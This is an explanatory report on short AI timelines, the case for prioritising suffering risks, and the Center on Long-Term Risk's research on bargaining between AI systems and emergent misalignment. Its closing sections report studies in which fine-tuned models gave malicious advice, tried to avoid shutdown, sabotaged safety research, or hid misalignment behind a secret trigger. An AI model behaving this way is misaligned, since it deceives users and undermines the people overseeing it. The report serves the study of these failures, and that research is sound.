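Some political strategies also become less appealing. People who think the Trump administration is unlikely to regulate AI might prefer to prepare for its successor. In early 2026, Kokotajlo estimated a 28% chance that AI would outperform top experts before the current presidential term ends in January 2029. He and his colleagues now give this a 35–65% chance of happening before 2028, so waiting for the next president has become much riskier.

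Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, draws the most drastic conclusions. Writing on 13 November, he put the median date for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028 if nobody slows development. He argued that many futures would then be safe only if companies paused or slowed down sharply in the following six to twelve months. He thought most people in AI safety who don't do technical work were pursuing plans that were unlikely to produce results by then.

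He recommends three alternatives for them. They could persuade AI companies to slow down without waiting for government, or press California to require a slowdown by law or executive order. They could also prepare to lobby the federal government, but he thinks this is promising mainly if there is an incident about ten times as serious as the attack on Hugging Face. A year is short enough to make a state government a better target than Congress, although US policy may matter on almost every timeline, as Delaney says.

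Jurkovic would like technical researchers outside the companies to measure how far AI research has been automated and how companies use their computing power, because a pause would depend on both. He also wants investigators inside companies to look for evidence of misalignment and hidden abilities. He thinks some people should keep working on alignment and control in case superintelligence comes anyway, and that staff should push their employers to accept sacrifices, such as those needed to keep AI reasoning readable.

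With three years to go, Hobbhahn assumed that nobody would stop and looked for technical safeguards that a racing company might accept. Jurkovic gives priority to making companies stop or slow down, because with perhaps one year left there may no longer be time to build good enough safeguards. Similarly, Lifland and colleagues say that companies are not on track to align an AI that could replace their researchers, and would ideally like the whole industry to pause while governments negotiate an international agreement.

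AI safety workers risk abandoning slow projects for a campaign that fails, and then finding that AI takes another ten years. They may also lose credibility. Ord expected critics to dismiss people who had talked about 2027 if the year passed without dramatic changes, even though most had never made a firm prediction. He advises people not to say things now that would discredit them if AI arrives late. A campaigner can follow this advice and still call for an immediate pause, by arguing that a substantial chance of catastrophe next year is reason enough to act.

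## The argument for putting suffering risks first

Hobbhahn, Jurkovic and most of the others discussed so far want above all to prevent an AI takeover. Taylor and MacAskill also asked how good a future without a takeover would be, but they measured this by the chance that it would be nearly ideal. People who put suffering risks first think the future could be far worse than an empty universe, and that making such futures less likely is more important than making ideal ones more likely.

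In *Arguments for and against a focus on s-risks*, Baumann (2020) divides the case for prioritizing suffering risks (s-risks) into three claims: people should focus on improving the long-term future, they should give priority to preventing severe suffering, and the best way to do that is to prevent the worst outcomes. The case needs all three claims, because someone who accepts only the second might campaign against factory farming today, while someone who accepts only the first two might try to permanently end ordinary suffering, such as that caused by disease.

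### How much suffering makes an s-risk?

In his 2017 talk *S-risks*, Daniel judged the scale of an s-risk by comparing it with all past suffering on Earth. He had in mind suffering about as bad for each victim as factory farming, but with vastly more victims.

David Althaus and Lukas Gloor use a different test for suffering risks in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016). The suffering has to be large relative to the expected future suffering that people might be able to influence. Expected suffering is the amount of suffering multiplied by its probability.

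For example, suppose one kind of catastrophe has a 10% chance of causing a thousand times as much suffering as has occurred in Earth's history, and another has a 1% chance of causing a million times as much. The expected amounts are 100 and 10,000 times the suffering in Earth's history. Both are s-risks by Daniel's definition, but the first accounts for only about 1% of the combined expected suffering, so it would probably fail Althaus and Gloor's test.

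Their definition is more useful for setting priorities, because any risk that meets it is a substantial part of the whole problem. But it also means a risk could stop being an s-risk because somebody discovered a much bigger one.

A future can include suffering on this scale and still be good by most people's standards. Althaus and Gloor imagine one with 10^35 happy individuals and 10^25 unhappy ones. Only about one individual in ten billion is unhappy, but the unhappy individuals still outnumber the people alive today by about a quadrillion to one.

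Other people use the term only for outcomes worse than human extinction, according to *'S-risks'*, a 2022 profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Whether the future with 10^25 unhappy individuals is an s-risk in this sense depends on how much their suffering counts against everyone else's happiness.

### How it could happen

DiGiovanni, in *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks*, published by the Center in 2023, divides s-risks into incidental, agential and natural ones.

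**Incidental s-risks** are by-products of something people or AI systems want. Factory farming is the closest existing example. Farmers don't want animals to suffer, but raising them in ways that cause suffering makes meat cheaper. People killed at least 10 billion land animals a year for meat in 1970 and about 70 billion in 2020.

Digital minds could suffer for similar reasons. An AI pursuing a goal unrelated to suffering might create vast numbers of simpler programs to work for it, and suffering might guide their behaviour as pain teaches a child not to touch a hot plate. The AI might also simulate the evolution of life on other planets to predict what kinds of aliens it could meet. If the simulations were detailed enough, the animals in them might feel hunger and fear.

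Daniel points out that humans, too, could create a great many suffering digital minds without noticing that anything was wrong, because the first digital minds able to suffer might be unable to use language.

All these examples depend on computer programs being able to suffer, which philosophers dispute. They also depend on suffering being useful, or at least on the assumption that avoiding it takes some effort. Most people would presumably design digital workers that don't suffer if that is easy, but many won't bother if it is difficult.

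**Agential s-risks** involve suffering that someone causes on purpose. A sadistic dictator with advanced technology could do this. People with sadistic traits may be unusually good at gaining power, because sadism tends to come with narcissism and a talent for manipulation. Many people who aren't sadists also believe that wrongdoers deserve to suffer. An AI could learn a desire for revenge from human writing, or from training that happened to reward spite.

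Threats are another reason to cause suffering on purpose. Daniel describes an episode of the television show *Black Mirror* in which a man wants a digital copy of a woman to run her house. When the copy refuses, he speeds up time for her, so that she endures months of solitary confinement while he waits a few seconds. He does this to make her obey, not because he enjoys her suffering. Powerful AI systems might threaten each other in the same way, and sometimes carry out their threats, even if none of them wanted anyone to suffer.

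**Natural s-risks** arise without anyone causing them. The Milky Way may have billions of planets that could support life, and animals on some of them may be starving or dying of disease, as wild animals do on Earth. A future civilisation might be able to help but decide to leave nature alone. If people spread wildlife to new planets, DiGiovanni would class the resulting suffering as an incidental s-risk.

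Efforts to prevent natural s-risks can make the other two kinds more likely. Only a civilisation that travels through space can help animals on other planets, but such a civilisation could also cause far more suffering than one that stays on its own planet. DiGiovanni therefore prefers to make future people more willing to help these animals if they do settle space, without making settlement more likely.

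Althaus and Gloor argue that people tend to underestimate the combined probability of many separate possibilities. If there are ten independent ways for an s-risk to happen and each has a 1% chance, the chance of at least one is almost 10%. This is a good reply to someone who rejects the idea because one scenario sounds far-fetched, but it doesn't show that the total is high. If each chance is one in ten thousand, the total is only about one in a thousand.

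### The lottery argument

Preventing extinction makes a long future more likely, but that future won't necessarily be good. Althaus and Gloor compare this to buying lottery tickets. A few tickets win a utopia, many win a mixture of happiness and suffering, and some win a nightmare. Whether to buy more depends on the average value of a ticket.

Althaus (2018), in *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization*, reduces the choice to two numbers. One is a forecast of how much happiness the future will contain for each unit of suffering. The other is a moral exchange rate, the amount of happiness needed to make up for one unit of suffering. In the simplest version:

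value of the future = happiness − (exchange rate × suffering)

Suppose two people agree that the future will contain 50 units of happiness for each unit of suffering, and differ only in their exchange rates. The person with an exchange rate of 10 values that future at 50 − 10 = 40 and considers it worth securing, while the person with a rate of 100 values it at 50 − 100 = −50 and does not.

The average can hide a great deal of variation, as in this invented example:

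| Future, if humanity survives | Probability | Happiness | Suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-utopia | 20% | 2,350 | 0 |
| Mixed | 75% | 40 | 4 |
| Nightmare | 5% | 0 | 140 |
| **Average** | | **500** | **10** |

The ratio is still 50 to 1, but almost all the happiness is in the near-utopias. Without them the ratio would be 3 to 1. So two people who disagree slightly about the chance of a near-utopia may get very different ratios.

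The example also shows why suffering-focused people concentrate on the worst outcomes. The nightmares have a 5% chance but contain 70% of the expected suffering. Turning them into mixed futures would reduce average suffering by 6.8 units, compared with 3 units from abolishing all the suffering in mixed futures.

DiGiovanni, drawing on Gloor's later work, gives two reasons to think the real future is like this. First, future people will probably want to end familiar kinds of suffering, such as disease, and will have the technology to do it without our help. Second, as far as anyone knows, the universe now contains very little suffering compared with what a civilisation spread across many galaxies could create, so suffering could increase by much more than it could be reduced.

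The next table compares two achievements. The first lowers the chance of extinction by one percentage point. The second lowers the chance of a nightmare from 5% to 4% and makes a mixed future more likely instead.

| Exchange rate | Value of preventing extinction | Value of preventing nightmares |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +4.9 | +1.8 |
| 10 | +4.0 | +14.0 |
| 100 | −5.0 | +136.4 |

The last column assumes that humanity survives. If survival had only an 80% chance, its figures would be a fifth lower.

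Someone with an exchange rate of 10 thinks the future is well worth having, but still does more good by preventing nightmares. In this example, preventing nightmares does more good for anyone with an exchange rate above about 3. So people can put s-risks first without believing that the future will be bad overall. But they do have to believe that the two achievements are about equally difficult, and the second might be much harder, because it means removing a fifth of all the nightmares.

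### How reliable are the two ratios?

Very few people have tried to estimate the ratio of future happiness to suffering. Althaus and Gloor report that some prominent effective altruists privately put it at a million to one. Althaus and Gloor themselves thought the ratio was probably above one, perhaps by quite a lot, but that nobody knew enough about the distant future to justify such an extreme figure. They also noted that technology has so far made life better for people but much worse for farmed animals.

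Kruus goes further in *Axiological Cluelessness*, arguing that people may be largely or completely ignorant of whether the future will be good overall. That ignorance would undermine the usual case for preventing extinction and, equally, any claim that the future is not worth having. It would weaken the case for preventing nightmares less, because a nightmare is worse than a mixed future regardless of how good the future is on average.

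The exchange rate is also hard to determine. Althaus suggests asking people to imagine a world where 100 people suffer extremely and everyone else lives in a utopia, and then asking how many would have to live in the utopia for it to be right to create this world. Someone who says 10,000 has a higher exchange rate than someone who says 200, and some people would say no number is enough.

Althaus doubts that there are objective units of happiness or suffering, so the answers depend on the details of the question. A person might demand many years of a flourishing life to make up for one minute of torture, but only an hour to make up for a week of depression. People may also answer differently if asked about preserving a world instead of creating one, or if asked again a few weeks later. He proposed giving a few hundred effective altruists about thirty such questions to see whether the same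 people always gave the high answers. If they didn't, it would make little sense to speak of a person's exchange rate between happiness and suffering.

Some moral views don't rely on an exchange rate between happiness and suffering. Some negative utilitarians think that no amount of happiness can make up for certain kinds of suffering. According to another view, the Asymmetry, creating a miserable life is bad but creating a happy one is at best neutral. On this view, the near-utopias in the lottery add almost no value, because most of the people in them don't exist yet.

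### Extinction and AI takeover

For a suffering-focused person, the value of preventing extinction depends on its cause. If a pandemic killed everyone, no one from Earth would settle space, so neither humans nor their machines could cause suffering there. If a misaligned AI killed everyone, it might settle space itself, which could involve digital workers and simulations that suffer. Preventing an AI takeover may therefore prevent an s-risk, while preventing a deadly pandemic mostly keeps space settlement possible, along with the risk that it causes suffering.

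A safeguard can also limit suffering without saving lives. Daniel gives the example of a superintelligence designed to shut down after a thousand years. The shutdown would come far too late to stop it from killing people, but it would end any suffering it was causing.

Althaus and Gloor worry that if people survived a disaster and rebuilt civilisation, they might have worse values and worse arms races than we do. If so, preventing a nuclear war could reduce s-risks, but building shelters to help people recover from one could increase them. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, weighs extinction and astronomical suffering together because measures that reduce one risk may increase the other.

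### Why alignment may not be enough

Sotala and Gloor (2017) argue in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* that superintelligence could either cause suffering risks or help prevent them. An AI that cared about suffering could run fewer simulations, or use workers that were slightly less efficient but didn't suffer. An AI indifferent to suffering would have no reason to make even a small sacrifice to prevent it.

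Alignment alone may not remove suffering risks. An aligned AI does what its developers or users want, and they may not care about digital minds any more than most people care about chickens. They might want to fill other planets with wildlife. If they are cruel, alignment gives them control of a superintelligence.

DiGiovanni argues that alignment isn't necessary to keep suffering low either. A misaligned AI that takes over the world might still cause little suffering if its makers removed any spite and made it good at avoiding destructive conflicts. Doing this may be easier than getting it to share human values. The Center studies bargaining and AI personas to try to take advantage of this possibility.

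### Near misses

Alignment research could even make things worse. Most possible goals have nothing to do with suffering. An AI with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible might cause suffering by accident, but it would have no reason to maximise it. The goals of an AI with almost the right values would directly concern happiness and suffering, so a small mistake about either, called a near miss, could be catastrophic.

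OpenAI made a harmless mistake of this kind in 2019. A bug reversed the goal of a language model it was training to avoid text that people rated badly, so the model learned to produce as much of that text as it could. A less obvious mistake would be to give an AI the goal of creating as many happy minds as possible but define happiness wrongly. The AI might then fill the universe with suffering minds. Also, if an AI cares about people, its enemies can try to coerce it by threatening to harm them.

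The researcher Brian Tomasik concludes on his website, Reducing Suffering, that promoting your own values more successfully can sometimes make the future worse by those same values. To see how, suppose that an aligned AI causes 1 unit of suffering, an ordinary misaligned one 10, and a near miss 1,000 (these numbers are invented).

| Progress in alignment | Aligned | Near miss | Ordinary misalignment | Expected suffering |
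|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 20% | 1% | 79% | 18.1 |
| Some | 30% | 2% | 68% | 27.1 |
| A great deal | 90% | 0.5% | 9.5% | 6.9 |

Some progress on alignment leads to more expected suffering than little progress, because it makes near misses more likely, even though it also makes an aligned AI more likely. With a great deal of progress, near misses and complete failures are both rare, and expected suffering falls.

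The result depends on how bad near misses are. If a near miss caused 100 units instead of 1,000, the first two rows would be equal. So in this example, moderate progress does harm only if a near miss is more than ten times as bad as ordinary misalignment. Nobody knows whether near misses are that bad, or how often alignment research produces them instead of successes.

DiGiovanni concludes that alignment work is unlikely to be a reliable way to reduce s-risks, but some kinds of alignment work avoid the problem. For example, developers could make AI systems that people can still correct, and put off giving any system a complete account of human values until they understand much better how to do it. They could also check for errors that would reverse a goal.

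### How likely are s-risks?

The published estimates disagree, and they are mostly comparisons with extinction:

| Source | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Daniel, 2017 | Not much less likely than extinction caused by AI |
| Sotala and Gloor, 2017 | About as likely as extinction |
| 80,000 Hours, 2022 | Unknown, but outcomes worse than extinction are probably much less likely than extinction |
| DiGiovanni, 2023 | The worst s-risks seem much less likely than extinction |

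Daniel, 80,000 Hours and DiGiovanni give no numbers. DiGiovanni also says that nobody has made a case for s-risks being highly probable.

Some of the disagreement is about definitions. 80,000 Hours thinks the future will very likely contain at least some suffering, and potentially far more than the past, because there may be so many more individuals. It gives a low probability only to futures worse than extinction. DiGiovanni's comparison is also limited to the worst cases, so it doesn't directly contradict Daniel's.

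Daniel argued that anyone who worries about extinction from AI should worry about s-risks too, because both depend on the same technology. This is only partly right. A misaligned superintelligence could kill everyone whether or not computer programs can feel anything. It could cause an s-risk as a by-product only if programs can suffer and their suffering is useful to it or hard to avoid. Each of these extra conditions lowers the probability. But a cruel human ruler could cause an s-risk without any misaligned AI.

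A common objection is that almost nobody wants astronomical suffering, so it is very unlikely to happen. Daniel replies that most wars and factory farms don't come from a desire to cause suffering either. These examples show that good intentions aren't enough to prevent suffering. But factory farming is only a precedent for suffering caused by indifference, not for suffering on a cosmic scale, so the case still rests mainly on reasoning about technology that doesn't exist.

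Sceptics may also see this as a version of Pascal's wager, the 17th-century argument that people should obey God because even a tiny chance of hell is not worth risking. Such an argument can justify almost anything, since someone can always invent a worse punishment. Daniel answers that he isn't relying on a tiny probability, because he thinks known science and history make s-risks likely enough to take seriously. If the probability really were tiny, the size of the stakes would be a much less convincing reason to focus on s-risks.

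### Rejecting the moral asymmetry

Many people think a unit of happiness matters as much as a unit of suffering. They may agree that the worst pain people feel today is more intense than the greatest joy, but explain this by evolution. An injury can end an animal's chance of having offspring, while no single pleasure improves that chance as much. Future technology might create happiness as intense as the worst suffering. People who weigh the two equally think the suffering-focused view is far too willing to give up an enormous amount of good.

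One reply is that people don't need to be sure of the suffering-focused view to act on it. People of nearly all moral views agree that extreme suffering is bad, but they disagree about what makes a future good. Some value pleasure above all, while others care more about knowledge, freedom or friendship. Preventing extreme suffering may therefore be a good choice for someone who is unsure which view is right, even if it isn't the top priority under any of them.

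Moral uncertainty can also be a reason to prevent extinction first. If humanity survives, future people will have had longer to think about ethics, and they can still act to reduce suffering if they conclude that it matters most.

DiGiovanni answers that this works only if thoughtful people are still in charge. By the time they reach a conclusion, an AI may have taken over, or settlers may have spread too far across space to coordinate. So waiting is safest in the futures where s-risks are least likely anyway. This is a convincing reason not to leave the whole problem to future generations. But survival still has some option value, because thoughtful people might be in charge and might discover serious problems nobody has considered yet.

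The other, practical reply is that so few people work on s-risks that the best opportunities may still be available, even to someone who gives happiness and suffering equal weight. In 2022, 80,000 Hours thought that fewer than 50 people in the world were working explicitly on s-risks. However, it did not find this decisive, because it knew of fewer promising opportunities in this area than in its top priorities. In July 2026 its website still listed s-risks under "emerging priorities" and not among its core problems.

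### Can anyone do anything about it?

Predicting the effects of a policy even ten years ahead is hard, and the suffering in question might not happen for millions of years, so something that seems helpful now could easily turn out to be useless or harmful.

DiGiovanni's main reply is that people may only need to predict the next few decades. A superintelligence would have good reason to keep its goals from changing, because it would stop pursuing its current goals if they changed. If the first superintelligence to gain control also locks in its goals, those goals could shape everything that follows. People can then influence the distant future by influencing which AI gains control and what its goals are.

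This makes the problem more manageable, but people would still have to know which goals lead to more suffering. Near misses show how easy it is to get that wrong. Persuading people to care about more kinds of beings could also backfire. It might make them kinder to digital minds, but it might also lead them to create far more of these minds, some of which would be miserable.

In 2023, DiGiovanni cited a survey that gave 2059 as the median date for machines outperforming people at every task. If the AI Futures Project is right, the goals of the first superintelligence could be settled within a few years. That would make work on suffering risks more urgent, but leave much less time to find out which interventions would backfire.

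DiGiovanni's other reply is to prepare future people to deal with s-risks themselves, for instance by studying the warning signs and building a community that will still exist when those signs appear. This requires less prediction, but it gives up the advantage of acting early and may achieve nothing if AI arrives soon.

### Would extinction be better?

If the future contains more suffering than its happiness can make up for, it seems to follow that extinction would be better. Many people think this conclusion is absurd enough to refute the view, but some philosophers accept it. Knutsson argues that the best possible population is zero, and that positive welfare doesn't exist.

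Most suffering-focused views don't go that far. Someone with an exchange rate of 10 who expects 50 units of happiness per unit of suffering thinks the future is worth having. Others think preventing suffering is only one part of morality and that people also have duties to respect each other's lives and plans. Killing everyone would violate those duties as badly as anything could.

Even someone who would prefer an empty universe has strong practical reasons not to try to create one. A failed attempt could leave a more violent world in which s-risks were more likely. It would also destroy any chance of persuading others to care about suffering, and nearly everyone would rightly try to stop it.

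Althaus and Gloor put most weight on cooperation. They accept that other people want humanity to have a long future in space, and think suffering-focused people should help make that future less dangerous instead of opposing it. DiGiovanni gives the example of one group lobbying against space exploration while another lobbies for it, which wastes both groups' money if their efforts cancel out.

A hypothetical example shows what the two groups could gain from a compromise. Suppose each group can choose a hostile project, worth 10 to itself but −8 to the other group, or a friendly one, worth 7 to itself and 2 to the other. If both choose hostile projects, each ends up with 2. If both choose friendly ones, each ends up with 9. But a group that chooses the hostile project while the other chooses the friendly one gets 12 and leaves the other with −1, so the compromise depends on trust.

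Cooperation is a good answer to the fear that suffering-focused people will act against everyone else, but it doesn't address the philosophical objection, because a person can cooperate and still believe that extinction would be better. Someone who finds that belief absurd still has a reason to reject the stronger versions of the view, though not to ignore s-risks.

DiGiovanni recommends better coordination between AI companies, partly to ease the race between them. Another reason is that AI systems trained separately by rival companies may have incompatible ideas of a fair deal, which makes conflict between the systems more likely. He also wants tighter security and stronger checks on power inside the companies, to keep malevolent people from taking control of a powerful system. Christiano and Kokotajlo want much of this too, for different reasons.

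## The Center on Long-Term Risk's research programme

The Center on Long-Term Risk has one research stream on each of two ways that AI could cause suffering on purpose. Powerful AI systems might threaten each other and carry out their threats, or developers might accidentally train an AI to be cruel.

This focus follows from the Center on Long-Term Risk's values, because an AI that hates people might keep them alive to hurt them. The *Model Persona Research Agenda* says the Center's researchers would rather a misaligned AI were indifferent than malicious.

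### From game theory to language models

The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2020 agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, was about preventing conflict between AI systems. It drew on international relations, game theory, behavioural economics and machine learning. According to the Center's *Research* page, the agenda still influences the organisation's priorities, especially its work on bargaining.

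AI systems may be able to make promises that others can check, for instance by showing each other their code. Two systems could then each commit to cooperate if and only if the other has made the same commitment. But each could also commit, before seeing the other's commitment, to demanding 60% of the same resource, and neither could back down.

In 2025 the Center decided to build closer ties with AI companies, government AI safety institutes and other safety researchers because it thought many promising ways to reduce s-risks depend on them, according to its *2025 Plans*. To gain their attention, it wanted a reputation for experiments on language models. It chose to study how models develop personas, after also considering how they behave in long interactions with each other and how AI assistants could help with research on strategy.

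Jesse Clifton stepped down as executive director in January of that year, and one of his two successors left in August. The other, Tristan Cook, runs the organisation, while Niels Warncke leads the experiments. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) asked for $400,000 towards the 2026 budget. The Center wanted to hire three to five people and keep twelve months of reserves. Its funders include individual donors and several foundations, among them Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), according to its *Transparency* page.

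### Safe Pareto improvements

A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) is a change in how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off, no matter how the bargaining would otherwise have gone.

Suppose two AI systems are dividing a resource. They usually reach a deal, but 10% of the time they make incompatible demands and fight, and each loses 10 units. That gives each system an expected loss of 1 unit. Now suppose they agree to bargain exactly as before, but to settle any failed negotiation in a way that makes each lose only 1 unit, for example by simulating a war and honouring the result. Each system's expected loss falls to 0.1 units.

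The two systems can make this deal without agreeing on a fair division of the resource. That is its main attraction, because even very capable AI systems might never agree on what is fair.

The hard part is making sure that both sides really do bargain as before. Once fighting is cheap, one system may demand more. If the other gives up an extra *x* whenever they reach a deal, its expected loss is:

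0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × *x*

This is more than the original loss of 1 if *x* is greater than 1. So a fairly small increase in one side's demands is enough to cancel the other's entire gain, and neither side should agree to the SPI without some assurance that this won't happen.

### Making conflict cheaper without encouraging it

One solution is to improve every outcome without changing the incentives. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) illustrates this with a version of Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and each chooses to dare or swerve. The numbers are the payoffs to the first and second driver.

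| Original game | Second driver dares | Second driver swerves |
|---|---|---|
| **First driver dares** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| **First driver swerves** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

The second driver can also concede, which gives the first driver 8 and the second nothing. The second driver would normally never do this, because it always does better by swerving. But conceding gives the two drivers a total of 8, while no other outcome gives them more than 6. If they can make binding promises to pay each other, they can share the extra.

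They agree to make their choices on paper first, and then to act and pay each other according to a fixed rule. If the first driver writes "dare" and the second writes "swerve", for example, the second driver concedes and receives 3 of the 8 units. If both write "dare", they choose at random between a real crash and both swerving. The rule gives them these payoffs:

| New game | Second driver writes "dare" | Second driver writes "swerve" |
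|---|---|---|
| **First driver writes "dare"** | −2, −2 | 5, 3 |
| **First driver writes "swerve"** | 3, 5 | 4, 4 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. No outcome is worse for either driver, and the choice between daring and swerving is strategically the same as before. If both drivers randomise so that neither can gain by changing strategy, each dares one time in six in both games, but their average payoff rises from about 2.7 in the old game to 3.8 in the new one.

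Making the crash less harmful would have the opposite effect. If each driver's payoff from a crash were −2 instead of −9 and nothing else changed, each would dare 40% of the time. The chance of a crash would rise from about 3% to 16%, and the average payoff would fall to 2.2. Trying to make conflict between AI systems less destructive could therefore leave everyone worse off if it makes the systems more willing to risk conflict.

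Sauerberg and Oesterheld also tested several kinds of SPI on random games, using 50,000 games for each size from three to nine options per player. Allowing players to pay each other made SPIs much more common and more valuable. It also tended to make agreeing on an SPI harder, because the players could divide the gains in more ways.

### Surrogate goals

The type of SPI most directly relevant to suffering is a surrogate goal, which Caspar Oesterheld proposed while working at the Center in 2016. Suppose an AI cares about people, and a rival might threaten to torture simulated people unless the AI hands over resources. The AI's designers could make it also dislike something harmless, such as someone printing a particular 50-digit number, and give in to threats about the number as readily as to threats about people.

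If printing the number takes slightly fewer resources than torture, the rival will threaten to print the number instead. It can extract only a tiny amount more than before, because the threat takes fewer resources to carry out. But if the AI refuses and the rival carries out the threat, nobody suffers.

This works only if the rival believes the AI will respond to both threats in the same way. DiGiovanni notes in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* that an AI could make up for any doubt the rival has by giving in to a threat about the number as readily as it would to a considerably more harmful threat about people.

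### Would AI systems use SPIs anyway?

DiGiovanni, who leads the Center's work on SPIs, thinks AI systems will probably use them by default. But he doesn't think this is overwhelmingly likely, because an AI can be powerful enough to cause a catastrophe without being good at reasoning about unfamiliar kinds of bargaining. The systems, or the people supervising them, could also rule out SPIs by mistake.

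If developers forbid an AI from changing its values without human approval, and a war between AI systems then kills everyone, no one can approve a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't reach any humans, which he thinks would add very little risk of misalignment. But an AI that wanted to change its values for other reasons might then have a motive to lose contact with people, so developers would have to write the exception carefully.

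Even AI systems that are free to use SPIs might refuse. They might expect others to bargain harder, or each might insist on a different SPI. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) studied when computer programs that can read each other's code would avoid these problems.

In one of their examples, two AI assistants are arranging a meeting. The first assistant's client values the three possible times at 3, 1 and 1, and the second's values them at 1, 3 and 1. If each assistant insists on its client's favourite time, there is no meeting and both clients get nothing. Each assistant could add a rule to its program to accept the third time if their demands clash and the other program has the same rule.

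DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, each side would want to be willing to renegotiate at least this far. The third time gives each client 1, the same as it would get by surrendering, so the rule doesn't reward stubbornness.

The assumptions are demanding. The programs must commit at the same time, neither side can expect the other to punish it for offering to renegotiate, and each must be able to check how the other's program would have behaved against a different opponent. Real AI systems might commit one after another and might be unable to check each other so precisely. DiGiovanni has since noted that one of the paper's algorithms offers its fallback unconditionally, so a rival has little to lose by bargaining harder, though he thinks this is easy to fix.

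### How promoting SPIs could backfire

An AI that expects an SPI to protect it may demand more from everyone, including rivals that refuse to take part. Suppose it demands 60% of a resource because it expects conflict to do little damage, but would have demanded 50% if it had known its rival would refuse the SPI. If the rival does refuse, the higher demand makes a real fight more likely. DiGiovanni isn't sure whether other systems would insist on ruling this out before agreeing to an SPI.

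The timing of a surrogate goal may also matter, because adopting one too late could make it useless or harmful. An AI that sets its demands after adopting the goal dislikes the threats it might provoke, so it has a reason to be careful. If its designers set the demands before it adopts the goal, knowing that any threats will target something they don't value, they have little to lose by demanding too much.

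An SPI also protects only the parties that are bargaining. DiGiovanni gives an example in which two AI systems disagree about what values to give their successor. One demands a 50% share. The other demands 80% and threatens to set off a doomsday device if refused. They agree on an SPI that rules out the device, but if negotiations fail, both still try to take over. A simulated war could also harm others if it were detailed enough to contain minds that suffer.

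SPIs don't help if each AI system values its rival's losses more than it minds equal losses of its own. Suppose each system gains *s* for every unit its rival loses. A war in which each side loses 10 is worth −10 + 10*s* to each, and a settlement in which each side loses 1 is worth −1 + *s*. Both prefer the settlement if *s* is below 1 and war if it is above 1. This is one reason the Center's work on malicious personas matters to its work on bargaining.

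### The April 2026 agenda

The Center published its SPI agenda in April 2026, after a February workshop at which outside experts criticised its ideas for what AI companies could do. The experts recommended more work on the theory and on testing models for clearly bad behaviour, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026).

DiGiovanni wants AI companies to keep the option of using SPIs open where this takes little effort, but he doesn't ask them to make large changes to how they train AI. To support this request, he plans to collect examples of current models making obvious mistakes, such as recommending an irreversible commitment without considering safer alternatives. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes how to design tests for these mistakes and what counts as an unambiguous one. He concentrates on clear mistakes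 because training a model to bargain differently in general could have bad side effects.

He also wants to work out when agents have good reason to accept SPIs, and to compile a simple checklist of decisions that could rule SPIs out. The remaining work is to prepare for AI that can do much of this research itself. The Center is building a benchmark to find out which parts it can safely delegate to AI. DiGiovanni reports that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about SPIs, even when given a lot of background material.

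Progress is slow because very few people are working on the agenda. Six of the Center's eight summer fellows in 2026 worked on personas, and only one on SPIs. In August the Center ran a four-week online course, partly to find people it could hire.

### Emergent misalignment

A language model learns from human writing, in which some traits tend to appear together. The Center calls a group of such traits a persona. If training strengthens one trait, the model may start to show others from the same persona.

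The best evidence for this is an experiment in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Betley, Tan and colleagues, including researchers at the Center. They fine-tuned finished language models, which means training them further, to write insecure code without telling the user. The models' answers on subjects unrelated to code then included malicious advice, deception and claims that AI should enslave humans. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

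In one control, the researchers changed the training examples so that users asked for insecure code for a computer security class, and the models did not become broadly misaligned. The code was still insecure, so the misalignment apparently depended on what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions. The misaligned models also behaved differently from models trained to accept harmful requests. In another experiment, the training examples contained insecure code only when a secret trigger appeared in the prompt. The resulting models were misaligned only when the prompt contained the trigger, so a tester who didn't know it would have missed the problem.

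A later version of the work, published in *Nature* in 2026, reports misaligned answers in up to 50% of cases, though even the affected models sometimes behaved well.

The Center on Long-Term Risk lists further experiments that found the same effect with much less sinister training data. In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on more than a thousand examples of reward hacking, or gaming the grading, in harmless tasks such as writing poems or simple functions. The model then wrote fantasies about becoming a dictator, encouraged users to poison their husbands and tried to avoid being shut down. Similarly, after Anthropic trained Claude to cheat on coding tasks, Claude sabotaged safety research.

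Training a model to have unpopular tastes can be enough to make it misaligned. After researchers trained GPT-4.1 to prefer things like out-of-tune recorder solos, 15.9% of its answers to the questions from the original experiment were misaligned.

Some evidence from models' internals supports the persona explanation. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports a "misaligned persona" feature that controls emergent misalignment.

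### Inoculation prompting

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested a simple way to prevent this. They added an instruction to the training examples that told the model to show the unwanted trait, then removed the instruction after training. They argue that a malicious example is less surprising to a model that has just been told to be malicious, so training puts less pressure on the model to change how it behaves in general.

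They first tried this on harmless traits. They trained GPT-4.1 on answers to school mathematics questions, all in Spanish and in capital letters, so the model would normally learn both habits. When they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English, often still in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish without capitals.

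Tan and colleagues also tested the method on emergent misalignment, using three sets of training examples that covered insecure code, reward hacking and unpopular taste. A single instruction, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", greatly reduced misalignment in all three cases. The models still learned the narrow habit in their training examples, such as writing insecure code.

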